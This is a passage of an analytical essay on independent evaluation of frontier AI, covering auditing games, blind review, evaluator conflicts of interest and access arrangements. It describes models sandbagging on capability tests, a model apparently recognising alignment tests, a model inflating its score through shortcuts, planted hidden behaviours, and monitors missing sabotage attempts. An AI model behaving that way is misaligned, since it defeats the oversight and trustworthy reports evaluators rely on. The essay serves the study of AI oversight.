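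When an evaluator finds nothing wrong with a real model, often nobody learns whether the model had no fault or the evaluator missed it. The organisers of an auditing game know about the fault in advance, so they can measure how often evaluators find it. A clean result is more reassuring when this rate is higher. Suppose one in five models has a serious hidden fault and evaluators never raise false alarms. If a team that finds three quarters of such faults reports nothing, the chance that the model has one falls from 20% to about 6%. If the team finds only a quarter of them, the chance falls to about 16%.

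Evaluators sometimes raise false alarms, and a team that called every model faulty would find every planted fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included harmless decoys. The game involved researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI, and was about sandbagging, where a model conceals its true abilities during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on at least one test. The red team could restore these two models' full performance to prove their ability. It also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

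The blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained them. A referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team's evidence. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It got no feedback between the two phases. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

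| Model | Sandbagging? | After first phase | After second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Taylor and colleagues count one of the five verdicts as correct after the first phase and two after the second. The blue team's average squared error was 0.63 and then 0.45, whereas an answer of 50% for every model would have scored 0.25. (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, so these scores may make it look worse than it was.)

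A report with only the final figures would have hidden that the team was right about Oak and then changed its mind. The probabilities the team recorded for each test also show that it was right partly by luck. It was most suspicious of Oak on a reasoning test, where Oak was not sandbagging, and less suspicious on the hacking test, where it was.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried further detection methods, but they don't treat these later successes as strong evidence that the team could have won. It is much easier to choose a method that finds a fault once you know where the fault is. For the same reason, people can't play an auditing game twice with the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues solved this problem by using an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, across 56 models. The agent investigated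 each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the most effective tool.

Those rates may not apply to real faults. The agent succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right, so false alarms did not count against it. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51% for the easiest kind of model and 22% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than problems that emerge more diffusely during training. The models also had quirks that the researchers had not planted, so the agent could find a genuine problem and get no credit.

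*AuditBench* also provides some direct evidence about how reading another investigation's findings first affects an investigator. In one set-up, the agent could read summaries of conversations that an automated tool called Petri had already held with the model. In runs where it read them, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without Petri, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri. The summaries helped the agent notice one model's deference to mistaken users, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts. But its successes at noticing a planted concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. People may react differently from an AI agent, but a human reviewer who starts with a developer's risk report could easily search less too, and mostly in the places the report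 mentions.

### A staged review of a risk report

An external reviewer could combine several of these procedures. Suppose a developer claims in its risk report that its monitoring would miss very few attempts by its AI agents to sabotage the company's code. A colleague who won't write the review reads the report first and separates the evidence from the conclusions. The reviewer then goes through six steps.

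1. **Record an initial estimate.** From experience with similar systems, the reviewer guesses that the monitoring would miss 30% of attempts.
2. **List the evidence that would change it.** The reviewer decides that missing fewer than 10 out of 50 staged attempts would lower the estimate, and missing more than 20 would raise it. The reviewer also asks for proof that the monitoring covers every place where the agents run.
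3. **Examine the raw evidence.** The logs show that the monitoring missed 4 of 50 staged attempts, or 8%.
4. **Record a second estimate.** The reviewer writes down 15%, because real attempts might be subtler than the staged ones.
5. **Read the developer's conclusion.** The developer puts the figure at 3%. It explains that two of the four misses came from a bug that it has since fixed, and the reviewer confirms this.
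6. **Publish the final estimate with the changes.** The reviewer lowers the estimate to 11% because of the bug, and then to 10% out of respect for the developer's greater experience with the system.

Readers who want a second opinion can use the 11%, which reflects the repair but not the developer's opinion. If the reviewer had published only the 10%, readers might have counted the developer's view twice. Unlike the physicists, the reviewer can change the answer after the last unmasking step, because the developer may know something important that isn't in the logs.

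Writing down an early estimate can bias the final one. Otgaar and colleagues cite an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then affected their final verdict. The initial 30% could likewise become an anchor, even though it rests on very little evidence. A reviewer could give a wide range at that stage or skip the early estimate.

### Objections to staged review

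It's often impossible to hide the developer's verdict from reviewers, because anyone who reviews a released model knows that the developer considered it safe enough to release. The reviewer may still not know the developer's figures or arguments, which probably influence a detailed judgement more than the fact of release does. An evaluator can give the review to somebody who hasn't read the risk report and require them to disclose anything they have learned about it, as Taylor's blue team had to. The field is so small, though, that it may be hard to find an expert who hasn't heard the main conclusions. The best solution is to begin the review before the developer has reached any conclusions.

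Reviewers also need context to avoid mistakes. Someone who reads monitoring logs without knowing what the system records may mistake a gap in the logs for a gap in the monitoring. But reviewers can learn how a system works without learning how safe the developer thinks it is. The supernova researchers aimed to hide as little as possible while still preventing bias, and a reviewer's colleague could follow the same rule. Sometimes an explanation will reveal the conclusion, in which case it's better for the reviewer to understand the evidence and record when they learned the conclusion.

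A third difficulty is time. Outsiders already have little time with a model before release. Taylor's blue team had 240 person-hours, or seven and a half working days for four people, and still didn't have time to run some of the training that would probably have corrected its mistakes. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* says that blind analysis usually takes longer than ordinary analysis. But most of the work in a staged review is examining raw evidence, which any thorough review requires. Recording the estimates and the reasons for them might add a few hours. If there are too many logs to read, the reviewer can examine a random sample. A review of a risk report also doesn't have to finish by a model's release date.

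The most serious objection is that blinding doesn't address who chose the evidence. A reviewer who sees only logs that the developer picked to support its conclusion may well reach that conclusion without having read it. The list in the second step helps a little, because the published review can show what the reviewer asked for and didn't get, but fixing the problem requires giving reviewers better access.

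Complete blinding is therefore realistic mainly for work that begins before release and for narrow tasks such as grading answers. The list of evidence and the published record of changes are practical in almost any review. A reviewer with time for only one extra step should write down an estimate after examining the evidence but before reading the developer's conclusion, because nobody can reliably reconstruct that estimate afterwards.

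## Conflicts of interest among employees and paid outsiders

Hiding a developer's conclusion from evaluators does little good if the evaluators already know which conclusion would benefit them. An evaluator has a conflict of interest if they have a duty to judge impartially but stand to gain or lose from the verdict. Having a conflict doesn't prove that their judgement is wrong. Experiments can test whether conflicts of interest usually distort judgement, and in which direction.

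### What each side stands to gain

Internal evaluators draw their salaries from the company whose model they judge, and many own shares in it. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations. An evaluator who owned 0.001% of a $1 trillion company would hold $10 million in shares, and would lose $200,000 if a postponed release cut the company's value by 2%.

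Shares also give employees a reason to avoid a disaster, but usually a weaker one. If releasing the model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that made the shares worthless, the expected loss would be $10,000, a twentieth of the cost of the delay. People outside the company would bear most of the harm, and the share price wouldn't reflect their losses.

The influence of deadlines and loyalty is harder to measure than that of money. The colleagues waiting for an evaluation's result have spent months on the model. Employees may also fear for their jobs. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) reports that two of the three people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Employees may also be biased toward finding problems, because many people join safety teams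 out of worry about AI, and a team that never finds a problem may struggle to justify its budget.

Paid outsiders may have more kinds of conflicts of interest than employees do. They may want the fee, another contract, or continued access to unreleased models. Their firm may also sell the developer other products or services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that assessors may own shares in a developer, particularly if they used to work there, because former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Assessors may also hope for a job at a company they have evaluated.

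Being employed or paid by a developer creates an incentive for leniency, at least towards that developer. An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still be biased. If it depends on donations from people who worry about AI, it may have an interest in finding danger. A frightening result attracts attention and helps justify more evaluation, while a long run of reassuring results might lead donors to give elsewhere. Staff who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe may also feel that they are failing if they report that a model is harmless.

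### The argument that payment biases judgement

The argument against letting developers pay their evaluators has four premises:

1. Evaluators do better if the developer likes their conclusions.
2. People judge more favourably when they work for the party that wants a favourable judgement.
3. They can't reliably notice this and correct for it.
4. Outside pressures, such as the risk of a lawsuit or a ruined reputation, don't correct it either.

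If all four are true, the verdicts of paid evaluators will tend to be too favourable.

Developers can argue that evaluators don't profit from pleasing them, because the fee is usually the same whatever the evaluator finds. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, such as cash or credits for using its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the compensation.

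A flat fee rules out a bonus for good news, but the evaluator may still want the next contract. Suppose an evaluator expects future work from a developer to be worth $3 million, and a harsh report would cut its chance of getting that work from 90% to 60%. The harsh report would cost it $900,000 on average. The true cost depends on how developers treat their critics. METR's experience is encouraging, since Anthropic gave it employee-like access some months after METR criticised part of the company's February 2026 risk report. But METR is well known and doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, so a small firm that relies on fees might reasonably expect worse treatment.

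There is strong evidence that people favour the side they work for. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked participants with a tie to one side of a possible sale to value the company being sold. The participants' judgements favoured their own side. The researchers then offered a clear incentive to be accurate, so anyone who had knowingly exaggerated had a reason to stop, but the bias remained. Private judgements were also consistent with public ones. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

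*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment of this kind. All the participants read the same information, but those who played the seller's auditor valued the company about 30% higher than those who played the buyer's. The participants were students and the client was fictional, so the bias might be weaker among professionals, or stronger when real money and colleagues are involved. The article also reports that 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous sets of accounts, and were on average 30% more likely to approve them if they imagined that the company had hired them.

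In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files. They falsely led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts scored each offender on two standard risk assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, and the largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations.

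If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The equivalent figure for reviewers who learned that a conference had rejected a paper was 58%, though the comparison is a little unfair because 0.85 was the largest of several effects. Among the experts, the effect was generally smaller on the instrument that relies mostly on recorded facts, such as previous convictions, than on the one that asks them to judge an offender's personality. As with the difficult fingerprints, bias had more effect where the evidence left more room for judgement.

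The experts' pay didn't depend on their scores, so OpenAI's promise of a fixed fee would not have helped. The experts may have hoped for more work from the side that hired them, or they may have adopted its point of view. Internal teams also risk adopting their employer's point of view, since they work every day with people who want to release the model. But lawyers in a court case hire experts to help one side win. An AI evaluator whose contract requires an impartial report, and whose professional reputation depends on writing one, might feel less allegiance. The experiment also compared the two sides only with each other, so it can't show how far either side's scores were from those a neutral expert would have given.

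It is less clear whether outside pressures correct the bias. Koivula and Tlaie cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. But that is one notorious case, and a broader study by DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between how much auditors earned from a client for other services and how willing they were to warn that it might go out of business. They suggested that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the gain from leniency.

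AI evaluators have less to fear from exposure than financial auditors do. When a company fails soon after its auditor approves the accounts, people notice and investors sue, but a model that an evaluator wrongly calls safe may never cause visible harm. In the example above, leniency is worth $900,000. If there is a 5% chance that anyone finds out, an evaluator who cares only about money will be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $18 million. At a 30% chance, the threshold falls to $3 million. But evaluators who sincerely believe their biased conclusions don't make this calculation, so the threat of exposure will help only if it makes them check their work more carefully.

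### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors' incentives change comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 of these plants for two years, during which about half continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

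For the other half, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were making them up. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied, and plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

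By those figures, 59 out of 100 plants broke the limit, but auditors reported only 7. Even if all 7 reports were correct, 52 of the 93 plants with a clean report were over the limit. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to 56%. If the new system cut the 52 false clean reports by 80%, to about 10, a plant with a clean report would have about a 20% chance of being over the limit.

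The experiment shows that people who seem badly compromised can become fairly honest when their circumstances change, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. Perhaps random assignment would have achieved little without back-checks, or back-checks would have been enough even if plants had kept paying the auditors. This matters for AI because developers and evaluators have mostly adopted single measures rather than the full set.

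Pollution is also much easier to check than AI risk. A second technician can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the results, but nobody can take a second reading of whether a model would help somebody make a novel weapon. The auditors in Gujarat were also reporting false numbers on a large scale, while the main worry about AI evaluators is that they will honestly reach conclusions that are too favorable. A remedy for false reporting might do less to correct honest but lenient judgments.

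### Who pays AI evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

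Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture would train 30,000 of its consultants to promote Claude to its clients. The companies also agreed to invest jointly in what Anthropic calls a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture, where they design new AI products together. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses trust Claude enough to buy it, and its evaluators' findings could affect that trust.

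Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. This gives it less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it also means Accenture profits when businesses adopt AI from either company. Accenture will be helping to assess whether advanced AI is safe enough to use, and it has a commercial interest in that AI seeming safe.

Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but the people there who handle Anthropic's account work for Faculty, and Anthropic's money could be a large part of Faculty's income. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to it in fees, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of the total. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, which was also well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partners who handled the account.

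Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. These are decent reasons to begin with a large company that can hire quickly, but they don't explain why it had to be one that also sells Claude.

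On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture doesn't meet the condition about other business. These conditions still allow a developer to pay its evaluator a fixed fee, which is more permissive than many critics of paid evaluation would like.

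Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. If so, some of them would benefit from a rule that kept large consulting companies out of their field. The rule could still be right. Since Enron collapsed, financial auditors have faced limits on consulting for their audit clients.

Anthropic's standard for independence is narrower than the letter's. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally either. Accenture could arguably meet this standard, because a company can have a large commercial interest in a partner's success without depending on that partner to survive.

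METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. It declined payment for its work on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so at least one evaluator can afford to refuse developers' money. Donors are unlikely to support a whole industry so generously, and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic funding unpredictable and insufficient for that purpose.

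### Unpaid evaluators still depend on developers

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's earlier statement that companies had given it "some kinds of non-public access" and compute credits. Credits can't pay salaries, but an evaluator that relies on them would have to spend more or test less if the developer withdrew them.

Access matters more than credits, because an evaluator without it can't examine unreleased models. Critics of the field argue that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with developers even when developers don't pay them. One critic reports that insiders say they can't criticise the companies publicly for fear of losing access. That report is second-hand and its sources are anonymous. METR has publicly criticised developers several times, although readers can't see any criticisms that an evaluator decided not to publish.

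Anthropic's arrangements for newer evaluators could make access a reward for favorable reviews. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers, with more access and greater freedom to publish in the higher ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Trusting evaluators more as they prove themselves is reasonable, but it gives SecureBio a conflict of interest, because the company it is reviewing decides whether to promote it. Anthropic could reduce this conflict by publishing its criteria for promotion in advance and leaving the decision to somebody who hasn't read the review's conclusions.

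Attempts to protect trade secrets can also make evaluators more dependent on the companies they evaluate. According to The Indian Express, developers and evaluators have discussed a rule that would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The rule would make leaks to competitors less likely, but it would also leave a small evaluator with a single client, which the independence rules for financial auditors are meant to prevent. METR's arrangement with Anthropic avoids this by separating the embedded team from the rest of METR. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. However, Anthropic generally withholds details of its models' architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies.

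Personal ties are another concern. METR's chief executive previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and people move fairly freely between developers, evaluators and government institutes. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but that policy doesn't cover friendships or investors who aren't executives. However, few people who have never worked near an advanced model know enough to evaluate one. Financial regulators have the same difficulty and hire from banks anyway. It would be more useful to ask whether METR treats Anthropic more leniently than OpenAI or Google when the evidence is similar. Its published reports could help show this.

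A developer can also get a favourable verdict from honest evaluators by choosing the most lenient one. Suppose that evaluators' estimates of some risk average 10%, but vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points because some evaluators are habitually stricter than others. If the estimates follow a bell curve and the developer knows the evaluators' habits, picking the most lenient of two will get it an estimate of about 8.3% on average, the most lenient of four about 6.9%, and the most lenient of ten about 5.4%.

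More evaluators would therefore make this problem worse, although a larger and more varied field is desirable for other reasons. Anthropic doesn't seem to have chosen METR for leniency, given METR's earlier criticism. But any developer that selects its own evaluators can still choose lenient ones, even if those evaluators refuse payment.

### Remedies compared with the Gujarat experiment

The researchers in Gujarat changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, but no current arrangement for evaluating AI changes all three.

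| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody systematically |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central pool | Other technicians, for a random sample |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No routine check announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | No routine check announced |
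| Koivula and Tlaie's proposal | An independent fund | The fund, mostly with developers' money | A second assessor |

Koivula and Tlaie's proposal comes closest. They want leading AI companies to pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million for a top company, about as much as large American companies pay for a financial audit. Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its partnership with Accenture, so lack of money is probably not the obstacle.

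A fund would end an evaluator's dependence on a single developer, but not necessarily its dependence on the industry. Developers share an interest in avoiding strict regulation, and if they controlled the fund, they could fill its list of approved assessors with lenient ones. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should provide the initial money and that an independent nonprofit should run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit's independence would depend on who appointed its board and whether companies could stop contributing after a bad year. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions because companies couldn't withdraw it.

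To keep developers from choosing lenient evaluators, a fund or regulator could assign one at random from those qualified for the task. Developers would sometimes be right to object that an evaluator lacks the necessary skills or security, because the field is small. The list for a test of biological weapons risk might have only three or four names. But a random draw from even three names would prevent the developer from picking the most lenient, and a developer with a security concern could be allowed to reject one name if it publicly explained why.

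Back-checks are the most neglected part of the package. Unlike changes in funding, they can expose errors in either direction. If donors and a sense of mission make an evaluator exaggerate a danger, paying it from a pool won't necessarily help, since the pool might reward alarming results too. For narrow results, such as how many tasks a model completed, a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the tests. For broader judgements, the fund could borrow from auditing games and occasionally give evaluators a model with a planted fault, or a harmless one that looks suspicious, without telling them it was a test. Evaluators who missed too many faults or raised too many false alarms would get less work.

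Evaluators would notice if the fund gave them an unfamiliar model, so the exercise would work best when they were already expecting a new one. It would also need the developer's help, which creates another opportunity for cheating, because a developer could warn an evaluator it liked.

Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotation, which would make an assessor stop working with a particular company after a set period. An evaluator in its final year has less reason to please a developer that can't rehire it, and its successor may discover what it overlooked, so rotation is a weak form of back-check. But a developer that chooses the successor can still pick someone lenient. Rotation also loses knowledge, because an embedded assessor may need months to understand a company's systems, and the next one has to start again while the developer's staff already know them. Rotating individuals within an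 evaluation organisation would preserve more of that knowledge but do less to reduce the organisation's interest in renewing its contract.

A ban on owning shares in the developer is cheap and easy to enforce, and it has few drawbacks for outsiders. The main one is that it may exclude people who have recently left a developer and can't yet sell their shares. An evaluation organisation could assign them to other companies' models in the meantime, though someone with shares in one company might also be too harsh on its rivals. For the internal team, a developer could pay its risk assessors in cash instead of shares. In the earlier example, this would remove the $200,000 loss from a delay, but not the conflicts created by salary, deadlines and friendships.

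Disclosure is the most common remedy and probably the weakest. Readers need to know that Accenture sells Claude, but they may not know whether to double its estimate of a risk or add a tenth. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people estimate how much money was in a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more than when they kept it secret, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Perhaps the advisers felt that giving a warning freed them to exaggerate. An evaluator with a professional reputation might not react that way, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict resolves it.

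If the Gujarat example applies to AI, a developer that wanted credible evaluations should stop choosing its evaluators, stop paying them directly, and let someone check their work. Giving up the choice will probably be the hardest for a company to accept, because it can't be sure it will like the evaluator it gets.

### What laws and pledges require

Most of the existing rules ask for independent evaluation and leave these three powers largely where they are.

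Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. The developer appoints the evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat appointed their auditors. There are two exceptions. A developer doesn't need external evaluators if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early enough and couldn't find anyone suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but it gives a reluctant developer a reason not to look very hard.

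Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028, improves the evaluator's bargaining position because the developer can't go without one. But a legal requirement doesn't by itself stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, since the audits in Gujarat were legally required too.

California's bills have focused on the evaluators. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body certified their models, and would have let the state's attorney general revoke that body's status if it lost its independence from the AI industry. The protection would have created another conflict of interest by giving developers an incentive to choose whichever body certified most easily. The attorney general's power was meant to counteract this, but it would have worked only if someone detected the loss of independence. AB 1405 proposed a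 public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by anyone on it. That could help make auditors with bad reputations lose business, a risk that seems to be one of the pressures keeping financial auditors honest.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is much looser. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC notes that it is still unclear who will fund the evaluators, how much access they will have and who they will report to. Anthropic mentions the accord in an announcement that also covers its work with METR, which takes no money from developers, and Accenture, which Anthropic pays and which helps sell Claude.

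## Access and control over the evidence

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still has to get most of the evidence from that developer. The developer has the unreleased models, their training records, the employees who know where the problems are, and the results of its own tests. Outsiders need all of these to find faults, but each one gives the developer a way to influence their conclusions.

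A developer that supplies a model chooses which version the evaluator tests. If the developer supplies logs, its monitoring software has usually flagged some entries as suspicious, and an evaluator who reads only those entries will miss any problems the software didn't flag. Employees explain their systems in the terms they use with each other, so an outsider may unknowingly adopt an assumption that everyone at the company shares. Internal results also show the evaluator which questions the developer considers settled. An evaluator who tested only the public model could avoid most of the developer's influence but would lose most of the evidence.

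### Which internal information to share, and when

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should share more of their internal team's methods and results with outside evaluators. The evaluators could then look for the team's blind spots and might notice a misplaced threshold. They could also interpret the internal team's scores properly. For example, a score means something different if the developer gave the model extra training for the task before testing it. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, since evaluators would have the time and context to check alarming findings.

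In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI describes two cases in which a score alone would have been misleading. In the first, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo could also read its reasoning traces, the notes it writes as it works through a problem. In 52% of the samples, the traces contained at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with none in a control condition. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if it suspected nothing. In the second case, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the attempts and found that the model had succeeded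 in some of them by exploiting shortcuts.

Both evaluators needed raw records but did not need OpenAI's opinion of the model. Raw records can still be selective, but they are much less likely than a written conclusion to anchor the reader. The experiments on anchoring and the results from *AuditBench* justify withholding the developer's conclusions until the evaluator has recorded a judgement, but not permanently. A developer that never shared its internal results, on the grounds that this kept evaluators independent, would also keep them from finding its mistakes.

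Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and read its answers but learn little else about it. At the middle level, they get a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information from the developer. At the highest level, they can examine everything inside the model, train it further, and get comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for major advances or when a release depends on the result. They also count time as part of access, noting that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

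These levels would make it easier to describe what an evaluator had, but higher levels combine more access to the model with more information from the developer. An evaluator worried about anchoring would want to separate the two, with full access to the model from the first day and the developer's conclusions later. The developer should still provide a complete list of the tests it ran, without the scores, at the start.

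### When the developer chooses which results to show

Suppose a safe model passes each of a set of tests with probability 0.9, a risky one passes each with probability 0.6, and the results are independent. An outsider chooses five tests, and the model passes them all. A safe model is (0.9/0.6)⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as likely to do this as a risky one. Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 88% sure that the model is safe.

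Now suppose the developer runs ten tests, shows the outsider five passes and hides the other five results. It can do this whenever the model passes at least five tests, which a safe model almost always does and a risky one does 83% of the time. The outsider still sees five genuine passes, but they now favour "safe" by only 1.2 to 1, so the same person should be just 55% sure that the model is safe.

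The hidden results could change which conclusion the evidence favours. The full record would favour "safe" by 9.6 to 1 if four of the five hidden results were passes, but "risky" by about 135 to 1 if all five were failures.

The outsider doesn't need to see all ten results to undo most of the damage. If they pick one hidden result at random and it is a pass, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 3.2. If a second result picked the same way is also a pass, the ratio rises to 7.3, nearly as good as five passes on tests the outsider chose. If the first pick is a failure, the evidence favours "risky" by almost 3 to 1.

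To do this, the outsider has to know that the other five tests exist, so a developer that wanted to mislead people would leave tests off the list. Automatic records of which tests ran on which models would make such omissions harder to hide.

Developers can also choose which models, training runs or months of logs an evaluator sees. An evaluator who can examine anything in one training run learns much less if the developer picked that run because it had the fewest problems.

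### The September pledges

In September 2026 the heads of two leading developers promised outsiders much broader access. Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman then made the same pledge for OpenAI, promising "employee-like access", as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

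The phrase is vague because employees of the same company can have very different access. METR later gave a more useful standard, which Mother Jones quotes in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". Under this standard, an assessor who studies monitoring would need access to whatever the monitoring team uses, but not to unrelated systems such as payroll.

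Anthropic's October agreement with METR comes fairly close. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, says METR's staff get office space, company hardware, and internal tools and systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except for certain categories such as the architecture of its models. OpenAI provides "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

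Anthropic's arrangement makes information available unless it falls into an excluded category, while under OpenAI's, somebody has to think to ask for it. This difference matters most for unexpected problems, since an evaluator can't request a log without knowing it exists. Anthropic has given this degree of access only to METR, though, and evaluators in its lower tiers get less.

### OpenAI's four agreements

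OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are examining different things.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
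| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from during the run, with training, evaluation and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

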